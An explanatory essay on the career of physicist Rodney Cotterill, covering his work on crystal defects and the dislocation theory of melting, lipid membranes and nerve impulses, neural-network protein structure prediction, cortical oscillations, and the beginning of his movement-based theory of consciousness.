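# Rodney Cotterill: from the physics of crystals to the study of consciousness

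## Training, crystal defects and the physics of melting (1933 to the early 1980s)

Rodney Cotterill (1933–2007) was a British-born physicist who spent most of his career at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) in Lyngby, north of Copenhagen. He first studied defects in metal crystals, and in the early 1970s he started using computer simulation to study how solids melt. From the mid-1970s he simulated the lipid membranes of cells, then moved on to proteins and neural networks, which are sets of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. In the 1990s he developed a theory linking consciousness to the planning of movement. In his last large project, CyberChild, he simulated an infant to look for signs of consciousness.

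Cotterill came from Cornwall. He took a first-class physics degree at University College London, a master's at Yale and a doctorate at Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory. He then spent about five years at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre near Chicago, before moving to DTU in 1967. The title page of *Evolution, Cognition, Consciousness, Intelligence and Creativity* (2003), his lecture at the American Museum of Natural History, still lists him there, and Physics Today's review of his textbook *Biophysics* mentions the course he taught at Lyngby for many years.

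Cotterill received regular recognition for his work in physics. The Institute of Physics made him a fellow in 1967, and the Danish Academy of Technical Sciences did the same in 1974. He won the Hans and Ellen Hermer Memorial Prize in 1978 for his computer simulations, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elected him in 1984, chiefly for his work on materials. He also held a 1973 D.Sc. in materials science from London University, but it is unclear whether this was an honorary degree or the higher doctorate that London awards for published research.

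### Defects in quenched metals

Metals crystallise in regular stacks of atoms, and these stacks contain defects. A vacancy is a site from which an atom is missing. A dislocation is a line defect along which rows of atoms are misaligned with their neighbours. An edge dislocation runs along the edge of an extra half-plane of atoms that ends inside the crystal. The Burgers vector, $b$, gives the size and direction of the mismatch. Gold, copper and aluminium are face-centred cubic (f.c.c.) metals, whose close-packed layers repeat in the order ABCABC. They can also contain stacking faults, where the order changes to, for example, ABCABABC.

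Heat creates vacancies. If forming each one takes an energy $E_f$, the fraction of empty sites at temperature $T$ is roughly $\exp(-E_f/kT)$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. For aluminium, $E_f$ is about 0.7 electron volts, which gives roughly one empty site in 7,000 at 650 °C and fewer than one in a hundred billion at room temperature. When a metal cools slowly, the surplus vacancies drift away to surfaces and grain boundaries. Quenching, which means plunging the hot metal into cold liquid, cools it too fast for them to escape. When the metal is later warmed gently, they gather into larger defects.

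All of these defects scatter electrons and so raise the metal's electrical resistivity. But a resistance measurement alone gives only the total effect, not how much each defect contributes. Cotterill therefore measured the resistance and then counted the defects in the same specimen under a transmission electron microscope.

He did this first with gold, in 1961. In quenched gold the vacancies collapse into tiny tetrahedra whose faces are stacking faults. He measured the rise in resistivity, thinned the specimen until electrons could pass through it, and counted the tetrahedra. He found that stacking faults add $(1.8 \pm 0.3) \times 10^{-13}$ ohm cm² multiplied by their area per unit volume to the resistivity. For single vacancies he gave a lower limit of $(2.4 \pm 0.4) \times 10^{-6}$ ohm cm for each atomic per cent. At that rate, a quench that empties one site in 10,000 adds only about one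 per cent to gold's room-temperature resistivity, so the effect is easier to measure in the cold, where lattice vibrations scatter fewer electrons. The method assumed that few vacancies cluster during the quench. Another group's measurement on quenched gold wires put the stacking-fault figure at $(1.0 \pm 0.2) \times 10^{-13}$, a little over half of Cotterill's, so at least one of the quoted errors was probably too small.

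Physicists at the time could not explain why dislocations in deformed metals raised the resistivity much more than theory predicted. One proposal was that the excess came from the ribbons of stacking fault that often accompany dislocations. Vacancies in quenched aluminium collapse into small closed dislocation loops with no stacking fault inside, so these loops provided a test of this proposal.

In *An Experimental Determination of the Electrical Resistivity of Dislocations in Aluminum* (1963), Cotterill heated aluminum of 99.995% purity, quenched it from between 600 and 650 °C into water, and held it at 70 °C for ten minutes so that the dislocation loops could finish forming. He measured resistivity at −196 °C. The length of dislocation per unit volume is $\pi d C_L$, where $C_L$ is the number of loops per unit volume and $d$ is their mean diameter. Dividing the extra resistivity by this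 length gives the resistivity of a unit density of dislocations, which averaged $(7 \pm 2) \times 10^{-19}$ ohm cm over five runs.

The loop count needed two corrections. First, some loops are invisible in the microscope because of their orientation relative to the electron beam. The invisible share could be as low as a sixth or as high as half, depending on the foil's orientation. Second, in a foil 2,000 ångströms thick (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), with loops about 300 ångströms across, more than a quarter of the loops should have looked cut off at the surface. The micrographs showed fewer, so Cotterill concluded that loops touching the surface slip out of the foil, and he used a smaller effective thickness.

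Cotterill could not correct for a third doubt in the same way. T. Federighi had suggested that some of the extra resistivity came from vacancy clusters too small for the microscope to resolve. Cotterill calculated that these might account for about 30% of it, which would reduce his result to around $5 \times 10^{-19}$. The original figure was about three times what other experiments implied for copper and about fifty times the theoretical value for copper. Even with the full reduction, it would still be about 35 times the theoretical value, and these loops contained no stacking fault that could explain the difference. Another group's measurements from the same years also suggested that most of the resistivity came from the dislocation itself.

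Small clusters of empty sites are easier to detect with positrons, the antiparticles of electrons, and Cotterill took up that method in Denmark. A positron entering a metal soon annihilates with an electron, producing two gamma-ray photons that fly off in almost opposite directions. How far they deviate from a straight line depends on the electron's speed. Inside a cavity a positron meets few electrons, most of them slow, so it survives longer and its photons leave in more nearly opposite directions. Neutron irradiation knocks atoms out of place in molybdenum, and the resulting vacancies can gather into voids, which make metals in reactors swell. In 1972 Cotterill and his co-workers published two papers on positrons in irradiated molybdenum, one on the photon angles and one relating the positron signal to void size. The first is among his most cited physics papers in AcademicInfluence.com's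 *Rodney Cotterill*, a publication list that also includes telecommunications papers he did not write. Another of his 1972 papers separated the positron lifetimes for vacancies and for dislocations in aluminium, which resistivity measurements alone could not do.

### One dislocation, atom by atom

At Argonne, Cotterill helped bring quenching specialists together for an international conference, which the laboratory held on 15–17 June 1964 with money from the US Atomic Energy Commission. He edited the proceedings, *Lattice Defects in Quenched Metals* (Academic Press, 1965), with three colleagues, including Masao Doyama, a physicist whose doctoral thesis at Illinois was on vacancies in silver. The Grainger College of Engineering's profile *Masao Doyama* credits Argonne with strengthening Doyama's ability to work in both solid-state physics and materials science.

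The two men also tackled a question that experiment could hardly reach: where do the atoms sit at the centre of a dislocation? Elasticity theory treats the crystal as a continuous solid. That works well far from the line and fails close to it, where the formula for the strain heads for infinity. In 1966 Cotterill and Doyama published a calculation for an edge dislocation in copper that treated the atoms one by one. Each pair of atoms interacted through a Morse potential,

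$$V(r) = D\left[e^{-2\alpha(r-r_0)} - 2e^{-\alpha(r-r_0)}\right],$$

in which $r$ is the distance between the atoms, $r_0$ the distance of lowest energy, $D$ the depth of the energy well and $\alpha$ its steepness. They started from a trial arrangement and shifted the atoms until the total energy reached a minimum.

Elasticity theory broke down within 9 ångströms of the dislocation line. The core inside that radius had an energy of 0.65 electron volts for each atomic plane the dislocation crossed, and the dislocation was 13 ångströms wide, or about five Burgers vectors. Cotterill and Doyama calculated these values without letting the atoms move parallel to the line. When they removed that restriction, the dislocation split spontaneously into two partial dislocations with a strip of stacking fault between them, and there was no energy barrier to the split.

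The energy of that fault was the least reliable number. It was about 30 ergs per square centimetre for the chosen copper potential, but it changed a great deal when they altered the form of the potential. A potential designed for aluminium gave about 250. The difference is at least consistent with the quenching experiments, since a metal with such a high fault energy should form loops without faults.

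Lawrence Bragg had argued in 1947, from an estimate of the core's energy, that atoms in a dislocation core are arranged much as they are in a liquid. Later writers on melting cited the copper calculation as confirmation of Bragg's estimate. That may be fair for the energy, but Cotterill and Doyama found that the structure of their core was neither hollow nor like a liquid. Still, Cotterill spent the next decade working on the idea that a liquid might be a crystal packed with dislocation cores.

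### Simulating a crystal as it melts

The copper calculation had no temperature in it. To watch a solid melt, Cotterill needed molecular dynamics, which computes the forces between atoms and moves each atom by Newton's laws in very small time steps. A run begins with atoms on the sites of a crystal and random velocities that match the chosen temperature. For noble gases such as argon and krypton, a common choice of force law comes from the Lennard-Jones potential,

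$$V(r) = 4\varepsilon\left[\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\right)^{12} - \left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\right)^{6}\right],$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the attraction and $\sigma$ the size of the atom. The program adds up the forces on each atom from its neighbours and then finds its next position. In one standard scheme,

$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) = 2\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) + \frac{\mathbf{F}(t)}{m}\,\Delta t^2,$$

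with a time step $\Delta t$ of around a hundredth of a picosecond for argon. Then it computes the forces again, and so on for thousands of steps. The average kinetic energy gives the temperature. To avoid an artificial surface, an atom that leaves one side of the box usually re-enters on the other.

Cotterill's group studied a two-dimensional crystal in 1972 and a three-dimensional one in 1973. It also studied small clusters and, in 1975, very thin crystals, which melt at a lower temperature than thick ones. The group's three-part series *Molecular dynamics studies of melting* deals most directly with dislocations. Despite the title, the first two parts did not follow atoms through time. Jensen, Kristensen and Cotterill (1973) introduced dislocations at random positions in a model crystal by displacing the atoms according to elasticity theory, then let the atoms in the dislocation cores settle.

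They tracked the pair distribution function, which gives the average density of atoms at each distance from a given atom. This function has sharp peaks at fixed distances in a crystal, but in a liquid the peaks are broad and die away after a few atomic diameters. Once the dislocation density passed a certain value, the model's curve looked like a liquid's. The model also gave the extra volume that a typical dislocation takes up, which led to a reasonable figure for how much a solid expands when it melts.

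The second result, the expansion on melting, is more impressive because it is a separate physical quantity that the model might easily have predicted incorrectly. The pair distribution function is a weaker test because it averages over every direction, so quite different kinds of disorder can produce similar curves. In the second part of the series, Kristensen, Jensen and Cotterill (1974) used the same sort of configurations to compute how the thermodynamic functions change across the transition. Jensen, Kristensen and Cotterill (1975) again examined structure and thermodynamics together in *Order-Disorder Transition Produced by Dislocations in an FCC Lennard-Jones Solid*.

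The third part, also from 1974, examined dislocations that arose spontaneously as the crystal melted. This addressed a possible objection to the earlier work, that putting dislocations in by hand shows only that they can disorder a crystal, not that real crystals melt this way.

If a liquid is full of dislocations, the same picture should also explain freezing. In *A Unified Theory of Melting, Crystallization and Glass Formation*, Cotterill, Jensen and colleagues (1975) described a liquid as a mass of crystal grains of nearly atomic size, with boundaries made of constantly moving dislocations. Below the melting point, any grain larger than a critical size grows into its neighbours, and the liquid crystallises. If the dislocations cannot move far enough in the time available, they stay in place and the liquid becomes a glass. This explains why high viscosity or rapid cooling favours glass,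 though most theories of glass predict the same.

Cotterill then looked directly for dislocations in simulated liquids. In *Cooperative Atomic Motions in a Simulated Two-Dimensional Liquid* (1979), he found groups of twenty to fifty atoms sliding past each other, much as grains slide in a solid. In a Lennard-Jones liquid that same year, he found chains of holes that might be dislocation cores. But the chains formed short segments instead of a continuous network. They also lasted less than the average period of an atom's vibration, so they could be called dislocations only in a loose sense.

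### The free-energy argument

The idea was older than Cotterill's simulations. Nevill Mott and Ronald Gurney had pictured liquids as extremely fine-grained crystals in 1939, and S. Mizushima and A. Ookawa each worked out a dislocation theory of melting in 1960. In his review *The Dislocation Theory of Melting* (1980), Cotterill described melting as a "sudden catastrophic proliferation of dislocations". The theory therefore had to explain why a crystal would go from almost no dislocations to as many as it can hold without passing through the densities in between.

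In a simplified version of the argument, a material at a given temperature settles into the state of lowest free energy, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. Each unit length of dislocation adds a core energy $e_c$ plus the energy of the strained crystal around it, which is about $(Gb^2/4\pi)\ln(R/r_c)$, where $G$ is the stiffness against shear, $r_c$ the core radius and $R$ the distance that the strain reaches. But because the line can take many paths through the crystal, it also adds entropy, which lowers the free energy. If it can turn in $z$ ways at each step of length $b$, a line of $N$ steps has about $z^N$ shapes, and the entropy per unit length is $s = (k\ln z)/b$.

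For one dislocation alone in a large crystal $R$ is enormous, and the energy cost wins easily. In a crowd the strain fields of neighbouring lines largely cancel, so $R$ shrinks to about the spacing between lines. With a length $\rho$ of dislocation per unit volume that spacing is roughly $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, and the free energy per unit volume becomes

$$f(\rho) = \rho\left[e_c - Ts + \frac{Gb^2}{4\pi}\ln\frac{1}{r_c\sqrt{\rho}}\right].$$

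Each new dislocation reduces the energy needed to add the next. The curve of $f$ against $\rho$ therefore bends downward everywhere, and its lowest point must be at one of its two ends, either no dislocations at all or saturation, where the cores touch and $\rho$ is about $1/r_c^2$. At saturation the logarithm vanishes and $f = \rho(e_c - Ts)$, so the perfect crystal has the lower free energy below $T_m = e_c/s$ and the saturated one has it above. At $T_m$ the density jumps, and the jump absorbs a latent heat of $\rho e_c$ per unit volume. Without the cancellation of strain, there would be no barrier between the two ends and so no reason for the transition to be first-order, meaning that it has a latent heat and a jump in properties.

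The argument depends on there being a maximum density of dislocations, a question Cotterill examined in a 1977 paper before writing another on cooperation between dislocations in 1978. A more awkward weakness is that the argument applies the elastic formula until the dislocation cores touch, although the 1966 copper calculation had shown that elasticity fails within 9 ångströms of the dislocation line. The theory gives a believable reason for the suddenness of melting, but its melting temperatures are less trustworthy.

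### Other criteria and the later evidence

Two older rules were meant to predict melting from the solid alone. Frederick Lindemann proposed in 1910 that a crystal melts when its atoms vibrate through a fixed fraction of the distance between neighbours, usually about a tenth. Max Born proposed that a crystal melts when it loses its resistance to shear. Both rules describe a solid at the limit of its stability. But ordinary melting happens at the temperature where solid and liquid have equal free energies, and a crystal can still be mechanically stable at that temperature. The dislocation theory is an attempt to describe both the solid and the liquid.

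Cotterill argued against Born's rule. He and J. U. Madsen published *Evidence against a crystal instability in melting* in 1980 and returned to the dispute in *Crystal instability and melting* (1982).

By then he had also come to rely less on dislocations. Cotterill (1980), in *Melting and the liquid and glassy states*, proposed that the essential event in melting is a change in the energy well in which each atom sits. The single well splits in two, and since an atom can then occupy either half, the entropy rises, by at most $k\ln 2$ per atom if the wells are independent. Defects matter in this account only as places where the split happens most readily. This is a considerable retreat from the 1975 view that a liquid consists of dislocations.

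The same paper called Lindemann's rule neither fundamental nor exactly true. Later work agrees that it is not exact. In *Vibrational density of states and Lindemann melting law*, Luo, Strachan and Swift (2005) simulated the Lennard-Jones system and found that the critical fraction rises by a quarter, from about 0.116 at ordinary pressure to 0.145 at extreme pressure.

Dislocations have done best in two dimensions. There a dislocation is a point, with an energy that grows as the logarithm of the system's size $L$, and so does the entropy from all the places it could be. With $K$ for the elastic stiffness of the layer and $a$ for the spacing of its atoms, the free energy of one dislocation is

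$$F = \left(\frac{Kb^2}{8\pi} - 2kT\right)\ln\frac{L}{a}.$$

When the bracket changes sign, bound pairs of dislocations can separate and the crystal loses its stiffness. Michael Kosterlitz and David Thouless started this theory in 1973. Bertrand Halperin and David Nelson extended it in 1978, predicting that melting should take two steps, with an intermediate "hexatic" fluid in which the directions of neighbouring bonds still line up over long distances. Both steps should be continuous, unlike Cotterill's catastrophe. In *Evidence for an orientationally ordered two dimensional fluid phase*, Frenkel and McTague (1979) reported a similar fluid in a Lennard-Jones simulation. Resistance to shear vanished at a temperature of about 0.36 in units of $\varepsilon/k$, while orientational order lasted up to about 0.57.

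Experiments have been harder to interpret. X-ray studies of xenon on graphite suggested continuous melting, but a simulation of one of these layers found a first-order transition that looked continuous only because atoms were moving between the layer and the vapour above it. Bladon and Frenkel (2004), in *Free Energy and Structure of Dislocation Cores in Two-Dimensional Crystals*, stressed that the nature of the transition depends critically on the energy of the dislocation core, the kind of quantity Cotterill and Doyama had set out to compute for copper. Two-dimensional materials may therefore not all melt in the same way.

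The dislocation theory of melting is less well developed for three dimensions. In 2000 its supporters were still refining it, citing simulations in which dislocations played a key part and experimental signs that line defects form near the melting point. Researchers continue to simulate the heating of crystals that contain defects. *Molecular Dynamics Studies of the Melting of Copper* (Matthai and Rainbow, 2017) did this with vacancies and dislocations at high pressure. Such results make it likely that dislocations help some crystals to melt, but they don't establish that a liquid is a crystal saturated with dislocations. Cotterill himself allowed in his 1980 review that dislocations might drive melting even if that description of liquids was wrong.

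Other theorists describe melting without assuming a particular mechanism. *Thermodynamics of freezing and melting* (2016) uses the properties of the crystal and liquid at one point where they coexist to calculate how pressure, density, the entropy of melting and Lindemann's fraction vary along the rest of the melting line.

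## From membranes and proteins to models of the brain (1976 to 1993)

Cotterill came to biology through the study of melting. In 1976, after several years of simulating crystals, he published *Computer simulation of model lipid membrane dynamics*, and *Field Effects on Lipid Membrane Melting* followed in 1978. A cell membrane consists mainly of two layers of lipid molecules, each with a head that mixes with water and oily tails that do not mix with water and point inward. At low temperatures the tails lie straight and pack closely, a state biophysicists call a gel. At higher temperatures the tails kink, and the molecules slide past each other more freely. For DPPC, a lipid common in laboratory work, this change happens at about 41 °C and absorbs latent heat, as the melting of a crystal does.

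Molecular dynamics was still new to this field. In *Simulation of a lipid monolayer using molecular dynamics*, Kox, Michels and Wiegel (1980) believed theirs was the first molecular dynamics simulation of a realistic lipid monolayer, a single layer of lipid on water. They confined the lipids' heads to the water's surface, with the tails pointing away from it, and found a first-order transition from an ordered, fluid-like state to a disordered, gas-like one. If they were right, Cotterill's model of four years earlier was either too schematic to count as realistic or did not represent a monolayer.

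Electric fields matter to membranes because living cells keep a voltage across them. In a resting nerve cell it is about 70 millivolts, which over a thickness of 5 nanometres makes a field of 14 million volts per metre. Many lipid heads are dipoles, with a positive and a negative charge a few ångströms apart, so the field tends to turn them. If the heads tilt differently in the gel and the fluid, the field favours one state over the other and shifts the melting temperature $T$ by roughly

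$$\Delta T \approx T\,\frac{E\,\Delta p}{\Delta H},$$

where $E$ is the field, $\Delta p$ the change on melting in the part of each dipole that lies along the field, and $\Delta H$ the heat needed to melt one molecule.

The change in tilt is small. Blicher (2011) put the average angle from the perpendicular at 68.7° in the gel and 64.1° in the fluid, but estimated that this difference would let even moderate voltages significantly affect melting. The resting voltage shifts the melting temperature by about a third of a degree, which could matter only to a lipid already close to melting. This figure assumes those angles, DPPC's heat of melting and a dipole of one electron charge displaced by 4 ångströms.

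### A phase change in the nerve impulse?

A nerve impulse is a brief reversal of the membrane voltage that travels along the fibre. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley gave the standard account in 1952, from experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. For one patch of membrane they wrote

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}m^3h(V-E_{Na}) - g_K n^4(V-E_K) - g_L(V-E_L).$$

Here $C$ is the membrane's capacitance, $V$ its voltage and $I$ the current arriving from outside the patch. The other terms are the currents of sodium, potassium and a general leak, each with a maximum conductance $g$ and a voltage $E$ at which the flow stops. The quantities $m$, $h$ and $n$ lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the membrane's gates are open. They change at rates that depend on $V$. When a stimulus raises the voltage, $m$ rises first, and sodium flows in and raises the voltage further. Then $h$ falls, $n$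 rises, and potassium flowing out restores the resting state. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated that the impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second; the measured speed was 21.2.

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how the gates behave but not what they are, and Cotterill tried to fill this gap. In *Does the Nerve Action Potential Involve a Localized Phase Transition*, Cotterill (1980) suggested that the impulse might depend on a phase change in the ring of lipid around each channel protein. A drop in the membrane voltage would alter the force on the dipoles in the lipid heads. Past a threshold, the ring would change phase, and this change around the channel would let positive ions through it. He discussed several arrangements of proteins that might work this way. His proposal kept the Hodgkin–Huxley ion currents and changed only the account of what triggers them.

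Experimenters could also test the idea. Anything that shifts the melting point of the surrounding lipid, such as an anaesthetic or a different mix of lipids, should shift the threshold for firing. A channel placed in lipid that cannot change phase at the working temperature should stop responding to voltage. Phase changes usually involve heat and a change of volume, so a firing nerve should show traces of both.

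In *Evidence for Phase Transition in Nerve Fibers, Cells and Synapses*, Tasaki reported swelling and heat production in many kinds of excitable cell, which he took as signs of a first-order phase transition. But he placed the transition in the outermost layer of the cell's protoplasm, which he compared with a synthetic gel containing calcium and sodium ions. His measurements support the idea of a phase change in nerves much better than they support Cotterill's ring of lipid.

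The proposed trigger has held up less well. *A lateral electric field inhibits gel-to-fluid transition in lipid bilayers* reports simulations in which fields along the membrane raised the melting temperature of three lipids, but fields across it, the direction of the nerve's own voltage, did not. One likely reason is that the lipid heads in the two layers face opposite ways, so a field that favours melting in one layer opposes it in the other. Biological membranes also tend to melt 10 to 15 degrees below the temperature at which the organism lives, a gap far larger than a third of a degree. Cotterill's idea could still hold if the lipid next to a channel melts at a different temperature from the rest.

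Meanwhile biologists found a voltage sensor in the channel itself. The amino-acid sequence of a sodium channel, published in 1984, contained segments with a regular row of positive charges, and altering those charges changed how the channel responded to voltage. About twelve electron charges move when a sodium channel opens, which at 70 millivolts corresponds to an energy of about thirty times $kT$, the typical energy of thermal motion. Fifty lipids tilting by Blicher's angles would supply less than one $kT$, even if the contributions of the two layers did not cancel. Lipids affect how channels work, but the channel does not need a melting ring to sense the voltage.

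Others have given lipids a larger role. In *A Qualitative, Molecular Model of the Nerve Impulse*, Kinnunen and Virtanen also proposed that a brief lipid phase transition regulates the sodium channels, but they added the more exotic idea that electrons move through a conduction band in the membrane's unsaturated lipids. Thomas Heimburg and Andrew Jackson went furthest in 2005, with a theory that the impulse itself is a soliton, a pulse of compressed lipid that keeps its shape as it travels. Heimburg (2019) compared the melting of membranes to the unfolding of proteins, which pressure, acidity or voltage can also cause.

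Supporters of the soliton theory point to pores in artificial lipid membranes. These pores often appear during a phase transition and open and close about as fast as some ion channels, as Meissner (2018) noted in *Proposed tests of the soliton wave model of action potentials*. Bursts of current alone are therefore poor evidence for a protein channel. A sharper test is to make two impulses collide head-on. Hodgkin–Huxley impulses should cancel, because each leaves behind a stretch of membrane that briefly cannot fire, whereas solitons should pass through each other. Heimburg's group reported in 2014 that impulses in earthworm and lobster nerves did pass through each other, but another Copenhagen group repeated the earthworm experiment and saw them cancel. Most neuroscientists still use the Hodgkin–Huxley account.

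### Neural networks and the shape of proteins

In the late 1980s Cotterill joined a group of mostly Danish physicists and chemists who were applying neural networks to proteins. Each unit in such a network takes in numbers $x_i$, multiplies them by connection strengths $w_i$, and passes the sum through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1:

$$y = g\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i - \theta\Big), \qquad g(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

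where $\theta$ is the unit's threshold. In a feed-forward network, the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. To train it, researchers present examples with known answers and measure the error $\mathcal{E}$ at the output. Backpropagation, a method that became popular in 1986, uses the chain rule of calculus to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and then changes every strength by $-\eta\,\partial \mathcal{E}/\partial w$, with $\eta$ a small number. After many rounds the network may also give good answers for examples outside the training set.

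A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty kinds, folded into a particular shape. Stretches of the chain often wind into an alpha-helix or line up side by side as a beta-sheet. In 1990, biologists knew the amino acid sequences of well over 20,000 proteins but the shapes of about 300. The older statistical methods predicted structure from how often each amino acid appears in helices and sheets. They correctly classified 50 to 60% of positions as helix, sheet or "coil", the name for everything else.

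*Protein secondary structure and homology by neural networks* (1988), which Cotterill wrote with seven colleagues, describes networks trained on proteins of known structure. Separate networks for helix, sheet and coil each took a window of consecutive amino acids and classified the middle one as belonging to that structure or not. The group then applied the helix network to rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein in the rods of the eye, and compared the result with evidence from electron microscopy and with an older statistical method. Rhodopsin was a demanding choice because it sits inside a membrane, while nearly all the structures then available for training came from proteins that dissolve in water.

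Two years later the group reported that neural networks predicted helices with 73% accuracy, citing four papers together for this and two other figures. The 73% probably comes from the rhodopsin paper, because the other three dealt with turns or with all three categories at once. A program that always answered "not helix" would do about as well, scoring around 70% if every position counted, because only a quarter to a third of the amino acids in typical proteins lie in helices. *Predicting the Secondary Structure of Globular Proteins Using Neural Network Models* (Qian and Sejnowski, 1988) reported 64.3% accuracy on the harder three-way choice.

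Better training alone would not have improved this approach much. In *Limits on alpha-helix prediction with neural network models*, Hayward and Collins found stretches just beyond the ends of real helices that their network could not distinguish from helix. These stretches could probably form helices if the folding of the rest of the protein did not prevent it. A window that covers only the neighbouring amino acids leaves out the information needed to distinguish these stretches from real helices.

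The group's next step was to predict which distant parts of the chain end up close together. Fredholm, Bohr and colleagues, in *A Novel Approach to Prediction of the 3-Dimensional Structures of Protein Backbones*, described the method in 1990. They replaced the shape of the backbone with a table of zeros and ones: $D_{ij}=0$ if the central carbon atoms of amino acids $i$ and $j$ lie within 8 ångströms of each other, and 1 if they do not. The table stays the same however the protein is turned or moved, and small errors in position hardly affect it. To get back from the table to a shape, the computer moves the atoms to minimise

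$$E = \sum_{i \neq j} g\big(d_{ij}(|\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{r}_j| - \theta)\big), \qquad d_{ij} = 1-2D_{ij},$$

where $\theta$ is now the 8-ångström limit, so each pair on the wrong side of the limit adds a penalty. With the true table for a small protein of 56 amino acids and a random starting arrangement, the program rebuilt the backbone to within 1.2 ångströms.

The network's input was a window of 61 amino acids, with 20 units for each, or 1,220 units in all. It had 300 hidden units and 33 outputs. Thirty outputs indicated whether the middle amino acid lay close to each of the 30 before it, and three classified it as helix, sheet or coil. The training set was 3,171 windows from 13 proteases, enzymes that cut other proteins. After two weeks of training and 200 passes through the set, the network made no errors on it. The group then tested the network on rat trypsin, a protease of 223 amino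 acids, and it correctly predicted 96.6% of the zeros and ones in the 30-place band.

Most pairs in that band are far apart, and immediate neighbours are always close, so a fixed rule with no learning would probably score above 90%. The test protein was also 74% homologous to one in the training set, though no two windows were identical. Qian and Sejnowski had put relatives this close into a separate test set. The band also left out contacts between distant parts of the chain, so Fredholm and colleagues could not start from a random arrangement. They began with the backbone of a related protein and finished 3 ångströms from the true structure. Proteins that share three-quarters of their sequence usually have backbones within about 1 ångström of each other, so if the starting protein was that closely related, its backbone may have been closer to the true structure than the final prediction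 was.

The group acknowledged that the network performed poorly when amino acids were added or removed, and that proteins with no close relatives would need new designs, not just more data. The work continued with three HIV proteins in 1990 and with *Protein structures from distance inequalities* in 1993. The publication list *Rodney Cotterill* gives 167 citations for the 1988 paper, slightly more than for any of his physics papers, and six for the 1980 nerve paper.

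AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, now predicts the structures of most single proteins from their sequences, often about as accurately as experiments measure them. Proteins that change shape or have no fixed shape remain harder to predict. Biologists use AlphaFold routinely. For example, *Functional characterization of optic photoreception in Lymnaea stagnalis* includes an AlphaFold prediction of the structure of a pond snail's rhodopsin.

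### The brain as a physical system

Cotterill's interest in the brain was in print before the protein work. *The Brain: An Intriguing Piece of Condensed Matter* appeared in 1986, its title borrowing the physicists' term for solids and liquids. Other physicists were moving the same way. In 1982 John Hopfield had shown that a network of simple on-off units $s_i$ with symmetric connections has an energy,

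$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}s_is_j,$$

of the same form as that of a disordered magnet. Such a network settles into low-energy states, and these can serve as stored memories.

Cotterill is not known to have explained why he turned to the brain. The membrane papers led naturally to nerve cells, and he may also have had a personal reason. One of his daughters has autism, and in 1985 he published a paper called *Fever in autistics*.

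That same year he published *The Cambridge Guide to the Material World*, an account of matter for general readers that won critical praise. The revised edition, *The Material World*, came out in 2008, the year after his death. Its chapters go from single atoms and chemical bonds through crystals, water, metals, glass and polymers to cells, plants and animals. The chapter on imperfect crystals covers the subject of his early research, and the one on the mind is titled "Enchanted loom", the physiologist Charles Sherrington's phrase for the waking brain. By arranging the book this way, Cotterill was in effect arguing that living things and minds belong in the same account as minerals and metals.

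Cotterill addressed the mind directly in *No Ghost in the Machine* (1989), whose subtitle refers to modern science and "the brain, the mind, and the soul". The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had coined "the ghost in the machine" in 1949 to mock Descartes's picture of an immaterial mind working a mechanical body. Cotterill also rejected that picture and looked to the workings of the brain to explain the mind. Rejecting a separate soul, however, does not explain how nerve cells give rise to experience.

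He edited two volumes for specialists, both published by Cambridge University Press. *Computer Simulation in Brain Science* (1988) included a comparison of random automata with disordered magnets, a model of how amphibians recognise what they see, and a chapter on a possible role for coherence in neural networks. *Models of Brain Function* followed in 1989, or 1990 according to some catalogues. It included a chapter by Daniel Kammen, Philip Holmes and Christof Koch on oscillations in networks of nerve cells, a subject Cotterill soon took up himself.

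In the late 1980s two German groups found that cells in the visual cortex of cats sometimes fire together in a rhythm of around 40 cycles a second. Christoph von der Malsburg had already suggested that cells responding to parts of the same object might signal this by firing in time with each other. In 1990 Francis Crick and Koch proposed that the 40 Hz rhythm underlies visual awareness, which made its origin important to anyone looking for a physical basis of consciousness.

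Cotterill and his Lyngby colleague Claus Nielsen proposed in 1991 that gamma-band oscillations come from signals passing between areas of the cortex. *Gamma-Band Oscillations in a Cortical Model* described a model of this the following year. In it, they simulated the primary visual cortex with realistic connections between its layers, and added forward connections, through which one visual area excites the next, and reverse connections, through which the second acts back on the first. With two areas linked in this way, the activity oscillated at around 50 Hz. One cycle at that frequency lasts 20 milliseconds, so impulses have about that long to reach the other area, set off cells there and return.

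They said only that the rhythm in cats may have the same origin. The gamma band is wide, roughly 30 to 80 Hz, and other circuits can also produce rhythms within it. *Synchronized oscillations in interneuron networks driven by metabotropic glutamate receptor activation* (1995) reported rhythms in isolated brain tissue that came from networks of inhibitory cells. Their frequency depended on how strongly the cells were excited and how quickly their inhibition of each other wore off. A 40 Hz rhythm therefore does not require a loop between two cortical areas, although longer loops may still contribute to it in a living brain. Cotterill had already linked the rhythm to the mind in a 1992 paper, *Gamma Oscillations, Association and Consciousness*.

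## A theory of consciousness based on movement (1994 to 2003)

Cotterill's 1992 paper linked consciousness to a rhythm in the cortex. Over the next few years he turned from the rhythm to the path that signals take through the brain, and proposed that consciousness depends on a loop through the areas that plan movement. He developed the idea in a 1994 book on autism, in papers for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* from 1995 to 2001, and in his book *Enchanted Looms* (1998). His long article on the loop appeared in *Progress in Neurobiology* in 2001, and his 2003 James Arthur lecture covers the whole theory in plain language.

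### Movement before sensation

Cotterill argued that in consciousness the stimulus is the animal's own movement, and the response is what comes back from the surroundings through the senses. In most theories of the mind, the senses detect a stimulus, the brain works on it, and a response may follow, with consciousness somewhere in the middle. Cotterill accepted this order for reflexes such as the knee jerk but thought it wrong for consciousness.

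In his 1998 book, Cotterill described the brain as "a stimulus-response device", a phrase the philosopher Majid Amini quoted in his review, *Enchanted Looms* (2001). Cotterill had changed his view by 2000, when he argued in *Did Consciousness Evolve from Self-Paced Probing of the Environment* that consciousness could not have grown out of reflexes, because a reflex needs a nervous system and single-celled organisms were exploring their surroundings without one.

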